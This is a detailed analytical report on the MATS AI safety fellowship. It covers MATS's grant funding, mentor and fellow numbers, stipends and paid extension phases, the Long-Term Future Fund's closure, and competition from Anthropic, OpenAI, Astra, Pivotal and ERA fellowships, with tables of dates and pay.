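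The number of mentors grew faster, from 57 in summer 2025 to a planned 100 a year later. Some of this growth reflects shared supervision. MATS described a "megastream" for summer 2026 in which dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organizations would pitch projects, and each project could have several mentors. With an average of 1.2 fellows per mentor, many of the 100 mentors must have had only one fellow or shared one.

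Applicants now have more time between the deadline and the start of the program, but about half of the increase came before the two-year grant, when MATS was funded by shorter grants. They had 52 days for winter 2023–24 and 92 days for winter 2024–25 (6 October to 6 January), and they have 135 days for winter 2027. Much of the extra time also goes into testing and interviews, so it helps applicants who need a visa less than an earlier offer would.

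MATS had also committed to dates before its funding was secure. In November 2024, at about the time Kidd was asking for money for the summer 2025 program, MATS had already published the program's dates and was accepting early applications from people who otherwise could not take part. Notice to mentors may have improved more than notice of program dates. In August 2025, MATS listed confirmed mentors for winter 2026 before most streams opened for applications, and a year later it was recruiting mentors for two cohorts ahead.

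MATS cut fellows' pay to $1,200 for a 40-hour week in the short-budget cohort, and pay was still close to that level in 2026. Fellows in winter 2024–25 received $12,000 for the program, and in 2026, more than a year after the reported grant, MATS was advertising $1,250 a week. The winter 2027 stipend is the first to return to the $1,600 a week that fellows earned before the cut, though inflation has reduced its value since then. When the money came, MATS apparently prioritized more places and cohorts over higher pay.

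MATS's cohort pages don't list staff numbers, but they show that MATS has taken over work mentors used to do. Each stream reviewed its own applicants in winter 2024–25 and summer 2025. By summer 2026, MATS was screening all applicants centrally and using large language models to score applications. Central screening spares mentors most of the reading they had to do in the winter when the budget was short. That could make it easier for them to agree to mentor again, though no one has surveyed mentors about this.

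MATS also has not published how many mentors return. According to Longterm Wiki, it had worked with 47 mentors across its first five programs by May 2024. If all 100 mentors planned for summer 2026 took part, at least 53 of them joined after May 2024, so most were fairly new to the program even if all the earlier mentors returned.

Perez and Shlegeris both dropped off the mentor list for winter 2023–24, but both advised MATS on choosing mentors a year later, and MATS advertised both as mentors for winter 2026. A retention rate based only on the summer 2023 and winter 2023–24 cohorts would count Perez as lost, since he had mentored that summer. Nanda has mentored throughout and had worked with about 60 MATS fellows by 2026. Even with the grant, three streams, under Garriga-Alonso, Emmons and Nasr, dropped out before or during the summer 2026 program. MATS gave no reasons.

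### Why the grant is a weak explanation for the growth

The order of events counts against the idea that longer funding produced MATS's growth. In winter 2024–25, months before the reported grant, mentors asked for nearly three times as many fellows as MATS could take. Mentors still outnumbered places in summer 2025, when MATS accepted half of the mentors who applied. The summer program began in June and the award came in May, so MATS must have chosen most of its mentors and fellows before it knew about the grant, unless Open Philanthropy had told it the decision much earlier.

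MATS had other reasons to grow. The AI safety field was expanding, and Coefficient Giving was giving away more money. AI companies were hiring safety researchers, and a company that lends MATS a mentor can observe possible recruits closely. The program's reputation had also risen. By late 2025 it could tell applicants that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 were working in AI safety or security, including more than 200 at well-known organizations such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

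Cause and effect could also run the other way. In early 2025, a funder would have seen that MATS had a surplus of mentors, rising applications and cohorts that had grown on short grants, which are all good reasons to offer a longer and larger grant.

The effect of the grant's length is also hard to separate from that of its size. MATS would probably have expanded with $11.8 million a year even if it had to reapply every spring. Separating the two would require a comparison with a similar program that received as much money through annual renewals, and none of the documented cases is close to matching that description.

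A longer commitment probably mattered most for the third cohort. An organizer can add ten places to an existing program when a gift arrives, as MATS did with donations through Manifund, but an additional cohort every year needs staff, offices and mentors for months that were previously free. Starting one with money that might run out after one program would have been a serious risk for MATS. This is an inference, since MATS has not said what it would have done with a one-year grant.

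If the two-year grant began in May 2025, it ends around May 2027, shortly before a summer program would normally start. MATS was already accepting mentor applications for that program in August 2026. Unless it has secured a renewal or has enough reserves, it is again recruiting mentors for a cohort it may not be able to pay for.

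## Extension phases: a second selection that depended on outside grants

A mentor who takes on a fellow for ten weeks often hopes for research that takes longer. MATS reported that in winter 2023–24, the median fellow's mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them, or about 20 hours over the program, on top of the time spent choosing them. If the project ends when the stipend does, the mentor may be left with only a half-finished experiment.

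Most projects were unfinished at that point. Fellows who stayed on after the winter program generally told MATS they did so because they had just begun to build momentum and were far from having results to publish. This fits the mentors' disappointment that the program had helped their research less than they had hoped. An extension phase gives a project time to produce results, and it takes less of the mentor's time each week because mentors meet fellows less often and research managers do more of the supervision. It should therefore make mentors more willing to return, though MATS has not published figures that would test this.

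### The outside grant as a test

The extension after the winter program ran from 1 April to late July 2024. MATS's leaders chose participants based on the mentor's endorsement, the grade on the fellow's research plan and whether the fellow had secured independent funding, usually from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy. MATS valued these grants partly as an outside opinion of the research, so the grantmakers acted as a second selector.

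Fellows wrote their research plans halfway through the main program. Each plan described a risk from AI, how the research might reduce it, and the work the fellow would do. Ten MATS alumni graded the plans, and the median score was 76 out of 100.

Of the 63 fellows, 50 applied for the extension. MATS accepted 36 of them (72%), and two more were still waiting for an answer when it published its figures. To fund the extension, 42 fellows applied to the LTFF, which approved 30. Another five already had grants they could use.

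The outside grant seems to have nearly decided who entered the extension phase. Thirty fellows had new LTFF grants and five had earlier ones, for a total of 35, and MATS accepted 36. The LTFF turned down 12 fellows, and MATS had also turned down 12. MATS did not say whether these were the same people, and its LTFF figures seem to cover only the 55 or so fellows who answered a survey.

The grantmaker's opinion was not fully independent of MATS's, though. In an older FAQ, MATS told fellows that funders would probably also ask for the mentor's endorsement, and that MATS's leaders usually deferred to the mentor. A strong mentor's support could therefore help a fellow with both MATS and the LTFF. MATS had also modeled the research plan on the LTFF's application form, and many fellows reused parts of their plans when they applied to the fund. Thomas Larsen, one of the fund's grantmakers, ran a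 workshop for fellows on how the fund made decisions.

This may help explain why MATS fellows did so well. The LTFF approved 71% of their applications, but only 24% of all those it considered in full between May 2023 and March 2024 (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, *May 2023 to March 2024*). MATS had already selected its fellows from hundreds of applicants, so they were probably also stronger than the fund's usual applicants.

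Some of the Long-Term Future Fund's borderline applicants were well qualified. *The Grant Decision Boundary*, the fund's set of fictionalized grants that it had narrowly accepted or rejected, describes an applicant who has published at major machine learning venues and wants $60,000 for six more months of independent research on AI safety. At the end of the winter program, more than 60% of MATS fellows considered their publication record an obstacle to a career in the field, so many of them would have looked weaker on paper than this applicant without a mentor's backing.

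The LTFF's standards also depended on how much money it had. Zhang and colleagues wrote that its bar for funding peaked around September 2023, during the shortage, and had returned to about its early 2023 level by the time they wrote their report. That autumn, 26 of the 60 summer 2023 fellows (43%) joined the extension, compared with 36 of 63 (57%) the following spring. The higher bar could explain part of the difference, but mentors had also hired more of their fellows after the summer program, and those fellows had less need for an extension.

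During the same period, the fund became somewhat stricter about grants for mechanistic interpretability because other funders and employers were paying more attention to the subject. This was a reasonable use of a limited budget. But MATS had already chosen mentors who worked on mechanistic interpretability, and 37% of the winter fellows' final talks were about it, so some fellows faced a higher bar because of their topic.

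Fellows who needed a mentor's endorsement may also have been less open about problems the mentor could have helped solve. MATS warned that fellows might hide problems from a mentor who would evaluate them for the extension and possibly for outside funders.

### More confidence, more worry about money

MATS asked fellows at the start and end of the winter program what stood between them and a successful career in AI safety research. Fewer named grant writing at the end, and it became the least common obstacle. At the start, 69% felt unconfident or very unconfident about submitting a proposal, and by the end 82% felt confident or very confident. But more fellows named funding as an obstacle at the end than at the start, and only publication record was named more often.

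MATS offered two explanations. Fewer mentors had hired their fellows immediately after the program than in summer 2023. Fellows had also just received a stipend when they answered the opening survey, so money was less of a concern, or at least less on their minds.

The drop in hiring explains the difference between winter and summer better than the stipend alone does. Summer fellows also received a stipend, and a larger one, yet funding became less of an obstacle for them during their program. Learning to write a good application helps a fellow compete for a grant but doesn't increase the amount available, and the LTFF's shortage may also have contributed to the difference. Its grantmaker had discussed the fund's limited money with the fellows.

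### What the extension produced

The 2024 extension included a useful deadline on 22 May, when papers for the NeurIPS conference were due. A fellow who started on 1 April, when the extension began, had 51 days to finish a paper, but a fellow who waited two months for a grant would have missed the deadline.

About 75% of the extension fellows published a paper, blog post or code. In one place, MATS reports that 57% of the whole group had a peer-reviewed paper, but elsewhere it reports 57% of those who had published, which would be about 43% of the group. No one dropped out. These results support the argument that mentors get more from a fellow who stays, but mentors and funders had already judged the extension fellows the most promising. MATS did not report how many of the other fellows finished their projects.

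Fellows who stayed on often still had to find funding after the extension. Of the 18 people MATS surveyed or interviewed about five months after it ended, a third were doing independent research, which usually requires another grant, and three had no paid position. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to and did. These 18 were only half of the 36 fellows, so the figures for the full group could be quite different.

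### MATS starts to pay

Block grants for extensions go back to 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* records an October 2022 grant of $457,380 to Conjecture, an AI company, for office space and other support for MATS fellows in London. But fellows still had to find money to live on. In 2024, the London office sent each fellow a separate invoice for a desk, which MATS said created extra work for everyone.

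In autumn 2024, MATS was still telling applicants that the extension depended largely on a mentor's endorsement and external funding. Open Philanthropy then began to fund fellows as a group, first with the small October 2024 extension grant listed in the previous section, then with a much larger award for the winter 2024–25 cohort. Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)* puts this award at $2,321,550, which would be about $30,000 for each of the 77 fellows if all had stayed.

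The award is dated March 2025, and the main program ended on 14 March. Unless MATS heard earlier, fellows were still waiting near the end of the program, as they had been when each applied alone, but now for one decision that covered the whole group.

By autumn 2025, 75 of the 98 summer fellows were continuing for six months, according to MATS. In January, MATS (2026) described the extension as fully funded for six to 12 months, with fellows selected on their mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of their work. MATS made this change sometime between autumn 2024 and January 2026, but in its older FAQ, which already listed the winter 2026 dates, it still told fellows to find their own funding.

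The default extension is currently six months, and fellows can later apply for another six. MATS pays $7,680 a month for living costs and housing and provides $8,000 a month for computing. MATS says it accepts about 80% of those who apply for an extension, but in its recruiting notice for autumn 2026 it wrote that over 80% of all fellows receive one. Both figures can be roughly right only if nearly all fellows apply.

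Nearly all fellows may well apply for the extension now. If MATS accepted 80% of applicants after summer 2025, about 94 of the 98 fellows must have applied for 75 to get places. In winter 2023–24, 79% of fellows applied and 72% of those applicants were accepted. On these figures, the share of fellows who continued grew mostly because more of them applied, and less because MATS accepted a higher proportion of applicants. More may have applied because they no longer had to win a grant, but the extension had also become longer and better paid.

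Pivotal has a similar acceptance rate, giving extension money to 70% of the fellows who applied for it. Fellows who expect a refusal may not apply, so this rate doesn't show that Pivotal is stricter than MATS. In a cohort of 25, a 70% rate would mean 14 extensions if 20 fellows applied, but only seven if ten did.

### The cost of paying for extensions

A fellow who can count on money from the program can plan one project lasting about nine months instead of a 10- or 12-week project that may not continue. The mentor can plan the same way and doesn't have to help with a separate grant application. One winter 2023–24 mentor had to contact MATS's leaders directly because the fellow's research manager could not answer questions about the extension. A short break between the two phases also becomes realistic, and it now lasts about two weeks, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*.

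At MATS's current rates, a six-month extension costs $94,080 if the fellow uses the whole computing budget. That is more than twice the $43,200 in stipend and computing that MATS offers a new fellow for winter 2027, although the new fellow also receives housing, meals and travel. Extensions for 75 fellows would cost about $7.1 million, while the LTFF paid out $5.4 million to all of its 141 grantees in the 11 months to March 2024. Unless a funder gives it money for extensions alone, MATS now has to choose between keeping a fellow and admitting a new one, which it did not have to do when outside funders paid for extensions.

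The program also loses an outside check. Blind review makes it harder to favor a well-known name, but MATS still runs the review and has an interest in a high continuation rate, which it advertises to applicants. The extension decision now affects more research time than the original admission does, since MATS estimates that the extension makes up about 60% of the time fellows spend with the program.

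When MATS pays for extensions, more also depends on each renewal of its grant. An autumn 2026 fellow who starts a six-month extension in mid-December will finish in mid-June 2027, a few weeks after the reported end of MATS's two-year grant, so a late renewal could disrupt the extension as well as the summer cohort. Under the old system, a cut to MATS's funding would still have harmed the program, but fellows with their own grants could have continued.

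### The LTFF closes

By the time the LTFF closed in 2026, MATS no longer relied on it to pay for extensions. The closure matters more to people leaving programs that don't fund them, and to MATS alumni looking for money afterward. The fund no longer takes applications, according to *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* by EA Funds, a grantmaking project of the nonprofit Centre for Effective Altruism.

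In the Long-Term Future Fund's announcement, its outgoing lead, Caleb Parikh, gave his own reasons and noted that the other managers might disagree with some of them. The managers had other work they thought would do more good. He also wanted to make grants that were legally complicated or risky for the reputation of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and over time he had narrowed the range of grants he considered in order to suit the organization.

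Extension stipends were grants to individuals, which he gave as one example of legally complicated grants. But he also wrote that most of the fund's grants had caused no such difficulty, so the stipends may not have been a problem.

A lack of money was not among his reasons. The LTFF had just under $1 million in July 2023, when it had to pause grants. When it closed, it had enough to put about $2 million into a new funding platform, Lightcone Commons, and leave about $1 million for a successor fund. The LTFF's managers planned to direct up to three-quarters of the balance, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and leave the rest to the successor. The rounded amounts suggest a split closer to two-thirds and one-third.

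The successor is the Transformative AI Fund. EA Funds expects most of the fund's grants to be below $150,000, so a six-month extension would fit. The fund accepts applications at any time and aims to reply quickly, but it has not promised a response time and has warned that the first few months would be slower. At MATS's rates, $1 million would pay for about ten six-month extensions, or about 21 if computing costs were excluded.

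A fellow who wants to continue a project may also not be the new fund's ideal applicant. EA Funds argued that the field has many fellowships and other ways to train people but too little support for new organizations. It still welcomes individual applicants, and it acknowledged that researchers who can't get money in time may choose a PhD or a safer job. But it wants more people to start organizations, and with a small budget it may have to choose between founders and fellows.

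### A quarterly round and a ten-week program

Lightcone Commons takes applications for small and early projects, including those run by individuals. Evaluators rank the projects they would fund, and donors choose which evaluators to follow or pick projects themselves. Donors who want to fund the same project share the cost (Habryka, 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). A fellow's chances therefore no longer depend on one fund's standards. But evaluators don't have to look at every application, so a request from an unknown fellow might get little attention.

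Applications for the first round closed on 22 August 2026, with recommendations due by 22 October. Donors then have two months to pay. Habryka plans a round every three months after that. The table applies this schedule to the dates of two MATS cohorts, to illustrate what a fellow would face in a program with the same calendar that did not pay for extensions. It assumes that rounds are exactly three months apart and that the extension starts two weeks after the main program.

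| | Autumn 2026 | Winter 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Main program | 28 September to 4 December | 19 January to 10 April |
| Halfway point | About 31 October | About 1 March |
| Extension begins | About 18 December | About 24 April |
| Last deadline for a decision in time | 22 August | 22 February |
| Decision | 22 October | 22 April |
| Latest payment | 22 December | 22 June |

The autumn fellow would have to apply five weeks before the first day, when they would meet their mentor. If they waited for the next deadline, on 22 November, the decision would come on 22 January, five weeks after the extension was due to start, and the money might not arrive until late March. The winter fellow could apply in the fifth week and would get a decision two days before the extension, but the payment could take another two months.

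Grant decisions generally come 61 days after the deadline. To hear before the extension begins, a fellow must meet a deadline in the first 23 days of a ten-week program or the first 37 days of a 12-week program. Deadlines are about 91 days apart, so if program dates have no connection to them, a usable deadline falls within a ten-week program about 25% of the time and within a 12-week program about 41% of the time. Even with a usable deadline, the mentor would have only a few weeks of work to judge.

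The Long-Term Future Fund's open applications were a better fit. Its median response time was 29 days from January 2022 to April 2023, according to Bergal and colleagues. At that speed, a winter 2023–24 fellow who applied at the halfway point, around 11 February, would have heard back around 11 March, four days before the main program ended. But half of the applicants waited longer, and one wrote in a comment on the fund's 2023 report that they had emailed twice in four months without a reply.

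Lightcone Commons has a faster route for urgent cases. Donors can give selected people, called direct grantors, a budget to spend immediately. If the next round awards money to the same project, the grantor gets the money back. These grants could pay a fellow's rent between rounds, and a single grantor could review a whole cohort's projects halfway through a program. But the fellow would first have to find a grantor willing to take the risk.

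### The expected gifts

Parikh also expected plenty of new money. He wrote that other funders were already discussing how to spend billions of dollars from employees of AI companies. In its announcement of the Transformative AI Fund, EA Funds cited an estimate by the writer Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to the amount people intend to give. She expects much of the early spending to be on making the transition to advanced AI go well.

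This is a forecast, and the top of the range is nearly three times the bottom. It covers all causes and counts money that people intend to give but may give much later or not at all. EA Funds was also asking for donations, and it argued that donors should support new organizations now so that those organizations would be ready for the larger sums.

The forecast has already affected some spending, though EA Funds' example is from another field. Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 funding for programs recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, from $175 million to $1 billion, partly because it expected giving to grow. It called the increase a one-off and warned that "future funding is far from guaranteed".

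For AI safety fellows, the amounts announced by August 2026 were much smaller. The Transformative AI Fund's first $1 million came from the LTFF's own balance. Habryka expected donors to give $15 million to $25 million in the first Lightcone Commons round. The named donors were Jaan Tallinn, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the LTFF and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, all of whom were already giving to the field. Some of the anonymous donors may work at AI companies, but neither announcement mentions a gift from an AI company employee. In early October, the recommendations from the Lightcone Commons round were still two weeks away.

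## Competition for mentors and applicants in 2026

Most of the large gifts that EA Funds expects from AI company employees have not yet arrived, but Anthropic and OpenAI already fund fellowships directly. Each offers fellows $3,850 a week, more than twice what MATS will pay in winter 2027. Anthropic also employs many of the researchers who mentor at MATS. A fellowship that has to wait for grants could therefore lose mentors and applicants to one that doesn't, though MATS already had a rival for both before either company program existed.

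### Astra in winter 2023–24

When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 mentors what they would have done without MATS, some said they would have mentored for another program. MATS did not report how many said this or which program they meant, but Constellation was running two programs in Berkeley at the time, the Astra Fellowship and the Visiting Researchers Program.

MATS had attracted these mentors despite being short of money, but its survey did not cover anyone who had gone to Astra instead. At least one mentor may have done so. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had dropped off MATS's winter list, and Aryan Bhatt, a former Astra fellow, recalls in Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* that he worked closely with Shlegeris as his mentor. Constellation doesn't date Bhatt's fellowship, but he was probably in Astra's first cohort, which seems to have run that winter. Daniel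 Kokotajlo, who had dropped off MATS's list for summer 2023, also worked with Astra fellows, and a scenario they began there became the forecast *AI 2027*. MATS's budget is only one possible reason either man mentored at Astra.

The two programs did not compete on fellows' pay that winter. Constellation set its stipend after MATS had cut its own, and matched the MATS rate of $4,800 a month. Astra now pays $8,400 a month, 75% more than that, while MATS pays $5,000 in autumn 2026 and will pay $6,400 in winter 2027.

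Astra also appealed to some of the same applicants. One MATS fellow wrote that without MATS they would have chosen Astra, and without either they would have continued their PhD. But only eight fellows thought they would otherwise have done alignment research with a mentor. Seven of them were students, and some may have had a university supervisor in mind. MATS had few competitors for the people who joined it, though the survey did not include anyone who had turned it down.

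### What the programs offer

The MATS stipend works out to $1,250 a week in autumn 2026 and will rise to $1,600 in winter 2027. Anthropic's stipend is $3,850 a week in the United States and £2,310 a week in the United Kingdom. Scholars World, a scholarship advertising website, lists the same dollar rate for OpenAI.

The British programs pay much less. Pivotal offered £6,000 for nine weeks, or £8,000 for senior fellows (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026, *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)*). ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, pays the equivalent of £34,125 a year (Opportunities for Youth, 2026), or about £656 a week. A fellow at Anthropic's London workspace earns about three and a half times as much as an ERA fellow or an ordinary Pivotal fellow.

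The table lists programs by the time between the application deadline and the start. The Anthropic dates come from Ogar (2026), the OpenAI dates from OpenAI (2026), and the ERA dates from C2D3's *ERA*, a University of Cambridge notice. Pivotal's computing figure is for its previous cohort and comes from *9 Weeks of Mentored AI Safety Research in London*. A dash means no figure or date is known.

| Program | Stipend per week | Computing | Length | Deadline | Decisions | Start | Days from deadline to start |
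|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal, third quarter 2026 | £667, or £889 for senior fellows | £2,500 or more in total | 9 weeks | 3 May | By 22 May | 29 June | 57 |
| ERA, summer 2026 | £656 | – | 10 weeks | 12 April | – | 6 July | 85 |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | $3,850 | About $15,000 a month | 4 months | 26 April | – | 20 July | 85 |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | $1,250 | $8,000 a month | 10 weeks | 7 June | Late July | 28 September | 113 |
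| OpenAI, 2026–27 | $3,850 | Up to about $15,000 a month | 21 weeks | 3 May | By 25 July | 14 September | 134 |
| MATS, winter 2027 | $1,600 | Up to $8,000 or $16,000 a month, depending on the track | 12 weeks | 6 September | Early to mid-November | 19 January | 135 |

MATS and ERA house their fellows, and Pivotal contributes £2,000 to housing for fellows who don't already live in London. The companies do not list housing among their benefits, so the real gap in compensation is smaller than the gap in stipends. But a MATS fellow's room and meals would have to be worth $2,250 a week to close the gap in winter 2027. During the MATS extension, fellows receive $7,680 a month, which also covers housing and is about half of what the companies pay.

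MATS has brought its computing budgets closer to the companies'. It offered $12,000 for the 12 weeks of summer 2026, or about $4,000 a month, and doubled the monthly rate to $8,000 for autumn. For winter 2027 it offers up to $16,000 a month in technical tracks, slightly more than Anthropic or OpenAI, and up to $8,000 in the others. MATS did not explain the increases. Experiments may have become more expensive, or MATS may be worried about losing technical applicants to the companies.

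Unlike a nonprofit, a company can also offer fellows a job at the company. Anthropic reported that more than 40% of fellows in earlier cohorts received a full-time offer. Business Today, an Indian magazine, gave a range of 25% to 50%, so the rate may vary between cohorts. A MATS fellow can also join Anthropic, but has to apply separately or impress a mentor who works there.

A company's budget may not be permanent either. OpenAI called its fellowship a pilot and did not promise a second cohort.

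### Waiting for an answer and giving notice

Applicants usually cannot resign from their jobs or get a visa until they have an offer. OpenAI has 134 days between application and start but may take 83 of them to decide, which leaves 51. Pivotal has only 57 but promises an answer within 19, which leaves 38. OpenAI's gap is 77 days longer, but a fellow who hears on the last possible day gets only 13 more days to prepare.

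Someone who must give a month's notice could just manage Pivotal's schedule if they resigned within about a week of the offer. Someone who must give three months' notice could not wait for an offer from Pivotal, OpenAI or MATS before resigning and still start on time. They would have to negotiate an early release from their job or ask the program for a later start, which MATS sometimes allows.

A long wait for a decision also means that an applicant may have to answer another program first. OpenAI, Pivotal and Astra all had a deadline of 3 May, the last according to *Astra Fellowship*, an announcement by the forum user bruce. A Pivotal applicant could expect an answer nine weeks before OpenAI's final date. Under the Astra announcement, a commenter who had taken the coding test asked whether anyone had heard back, to find out whether Constellation was replying in batches or had already rejected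 everyone else.

The notice period matters most to people who need a visa, but they also have fewer programs to choose from. Anthropic's posting for the May and July 2026 cohorts said that it could not sponsor visas and that fellows needed permission to work in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. OpenAI supports J-1 exchange visitor visas and can accept some students who already hold F-1 visas. MATS provides J-1 visas for Berkeley but no visa support for London. ERA also offers visa support. About half of MATS fellows are international, and those without the work permission Anthropic required could not have gone there instead, regardless of pay.

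These gaps are weak evidence of when each program's money arrived. MATS was short of money when it left only 52 days for winter 2023–24, but Pivotal gave no sign that late funding explains its 57. The gap also varies within a program. *ERA:AI Winter 2027 Fellowship* lists a deadline of 13 September, 127 days before the 18 January start, compared with 85 days for the summer. Anthropic, which could have paid at any time, first asked for applications to its July cohort by 12 January, 189 days ahead, but later accepted them until April, which left a fairly short gap.

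### Mentors on several lists

The Anthropic researchers at MATS run a joint stream, for which MATS's *Anthropic* lists 11 mentors: Ethan Perez, Kyle Fish, Samuel Marks, Sam Bowman, Joe Benton, Stephen McAleer, Nicholas Carlini, Trenton Bricken, Sara Price, Fabien Roger and Jack Lindsey. Nine of them, all except McAleer and Lindsey, were also among the 15 potential mentors Anthropic named for its own May and July 2026 cohorts. Lindsey had mentored Anthropic fellows on an earlier project, so at least ten of the 11 have some connection with the company's program.

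Bowman and Perez were both on MATS's list for winter 2026, its ninth program, and Business Today named both as potential mentors at Anthropic that May. Anthropic therefore hasn't simply taken these mentors away from MATS. However, the lists don't show how many fellows each mentor took, or whether they took any in a particular cohort. The count also covers only one company. OpenAI's 16 potential mentors include Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who are also on Astra's list, but it is unclear how many of the 16 also mentor at MATS.

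Two programs can list the same mentor more easily than they can share that mentor's time. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* gave late September or October 2026 as the expected start of Anthropic's next cohort, and the MATS autumn program began on 28 September. The overlap will probably recur in winter, since USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) gives January 2027 as the expected start of another Anthropic cohort. At two hours a week per fellow, the median at MATS in winter 2023–24, a mentor with two fellows in each program would spend about a fifth of a normal working week on mentoring.

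The joint stream makes this easier to manage. Applicants apply once to the whole group of mentors, who pitch projects when the program begins. Fellows try projects for about a week. From the second week, each works on one project led by the mentor who pitched it, sometimes with co-mentors. If one mentor is too busy with Anthropic's own fellows, another can offer a project instead. MATS described the same arrangement for autumn 2026.

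ERA is flexible in another way, because it matches fellows with mentors only after making its final offers, according to ERA's *About the Fellowship*. If a possible mentor drops out, ERA can still keep every fellow's place. Losing a mentor would be more disruptive for a program like Pivotal, where people apply to named researchers.

Constellation's list for Astra gives the best hint of how employers treat outside mentoring. An asterisk marks Benton, Korbak and Wang as taking part through their employers' fellowship programs, which Constellation helps run. Employers may prefer this arrangement because it keeps their researchers' mentoring in one program. But the note doesn't mention a ban on other mentoring, and Benton is also on the MATS list, so Anthropic evidently allows at least some of its staff to mentor elsewhere. Any limit on their hours would probably be in internal rules rather than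 a notice for applicants.

Astra mentor Owain Evans, who works at the nonprofit Truthful AI, also helped Marks supervise Anthropic fellows on a study of how language models pass on traits through hidden signals in data. Constellation handles Anthropic's fellowship applications and interviews, provides workspace for both companies' fellows, and runs Astra as its own program.

The three unexplained withdrawals from MATS's summer 2026 program don't show whether mentors left for company programs. A mentor may also stay with MATS but take fewer of its fellows and more from their employer's program, and no public list would reveal the change.

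Mentors who work for a company would be among the easiest for MATS to lose if a late grant decision left it unable to confirm their slots. They would keep their salaries during the delay, so they could wait for an answer, but they have less reason to because they can take fellows from their employer's program without changing jobs or research topics.

### Whether companies enlarge the pool

Companies may be taking applicants that nonprofits would otherwise have admitted, or attracting people who would not otherwise have applied to a fellowship. Built In supports the second explanation, describing Anthropic's program as a way to expand the pool of people working in AI by accepting those who have no publications or are changing fields. The program's pay of $3,850 a week may also attract engineers who could not afford to live on a MATS stipend. But OpenAI and MATS also welcome people without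 machine learning experience, so the companies aren't looking only at applicants the nonprofits would overlook.

Applicant totals can't show whether company programs are drawing people away from the fellowships, because someone who applies to several programs is counted in each. MATS received 52% more applications for summer 2026 than for summer 2025, which suggests that company programs were not depleting its applicant pool. But applying to several programs has also become easy. MATS's general form takes one to two hours and ERA's takes about two. Pivotal shortened its form so that most people would need less than an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor. In 2026, someone could have applied to ERA, Anthropic, OpenAI, Astra, Pivotal and MATS in the eight weeks between 12 April and 7 June.

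When people apply to several programs, every program looks more selective. Suppose 1,000 people apply to three programs with 30 places each. If everyone applies to all three, each program has an acceptance rate of 3%. If each person applies to only one and applications are split evenly, the rate is 9%. In both cases, 90 of the 1,000 can get a place. Pivotal typically accepts about 3% of applicants, which implies roughly 800 applicants for 25 places, but many of them had probably applied elsewhere too.

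Fellows can also do one program after another. According to Häberli and colleagues, some Pivotal alumni went on to Anthropic's fellowship. The 2026 dates would have let someone finish Pivotal on 28 August, or ERA on 11 September, and start at OpenAI on 14 September, but only by giving up any extension. Pivotal had accepted about 90% of extension applicants in its previous cohort. The company would get a better-trained fellow, and the grant-funded program would lose some of the later research it had hoped to support.

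The MATS autumn program competes more directly with OpenAI's fellowship. Both are full-time and have places for fellows in Berkeley, and OpenAI's overlaps with all ten weeks of the MATS program. OpenAI's fellowship runs until 5 February, so its fellows will also miss the start of the MATS winter program. MATS and ERA begin within a day of each other in January, and Anthropic's program probably starts that month too.

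Competition is probably strongest for people who want to run experiments on AI models. MATS also has tracks for theory, policy, biosecurity and founding organizations, where the companies offer fewer places, although Anthropic had added fellowships in economics and policy by May 2026.

### Offers that people did not accept

The best available figure on offer acceptance comes from MATS, where 108 of the 126 people with an offer for summer 2026 had accepted by May. Some of the other 18 (14%) may not have answered yet, but most had probably had several weeks to decide, because MATS had planned to notify people between mid-March and early April.

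Even if all 18 people who declined MATS's offer did so to join a company program, MATS would have lost one in seven of the people it chose. Some of them presumably had other reasons, such as a job, a PhD place or a visa problem. MATS could also replace them from its waiting list, with people it rated only slightly lower.

The figure leaves out people who withdrew before MATS made its offers and those who never applied because they preferred a company. If those groups included many of the best candidates, the average MATS fellow should have become weaker as the company programs grew. But mentors gave their highest ratings to the winter 2026 fellows, more than a year after Anthropic launched its program in December 2024. The ratings cover only fellows who came, so MATS may still have lost even better candidates.

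It is also unknown how many applicants received offers from more than one program. MATS's matching process prevents multiple offers across its own streams, but separate programs have no such arrangement. An applicant can hold offers from two programs while people on both waiting lists wait, and may be the only person who knows about both offers.

Pivotal and ERA may lose a larger share of their chosen applicants than MATS does, because they pay less and are less well known. Neither has published how many offers it made or how many people declined. Pivotal pays $1,000 to anyone who recommends a successful applicant. It has about 33 applicants for every place, so the payment is presumably meant to find unusually strong people who would not otherwise apply.

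A program that can't match the companies' pay can still make its offers earlier. Pivotal's applicants had to decide long before OpenAI's last decision date, and some would probably have taken a definite place at Pivotal over a possible one at OpenAI. MATS did not have this advantage in autumn 2026. Its offers were due in late July, according to MATS, and OpenAI had promised its own by 25 July. If MATS had delayed its offers by two weeks while waiting for a grant, an applicant accepted by both would at first have had only OpenAI's offer, which paid three times MATS's weekly stipend.
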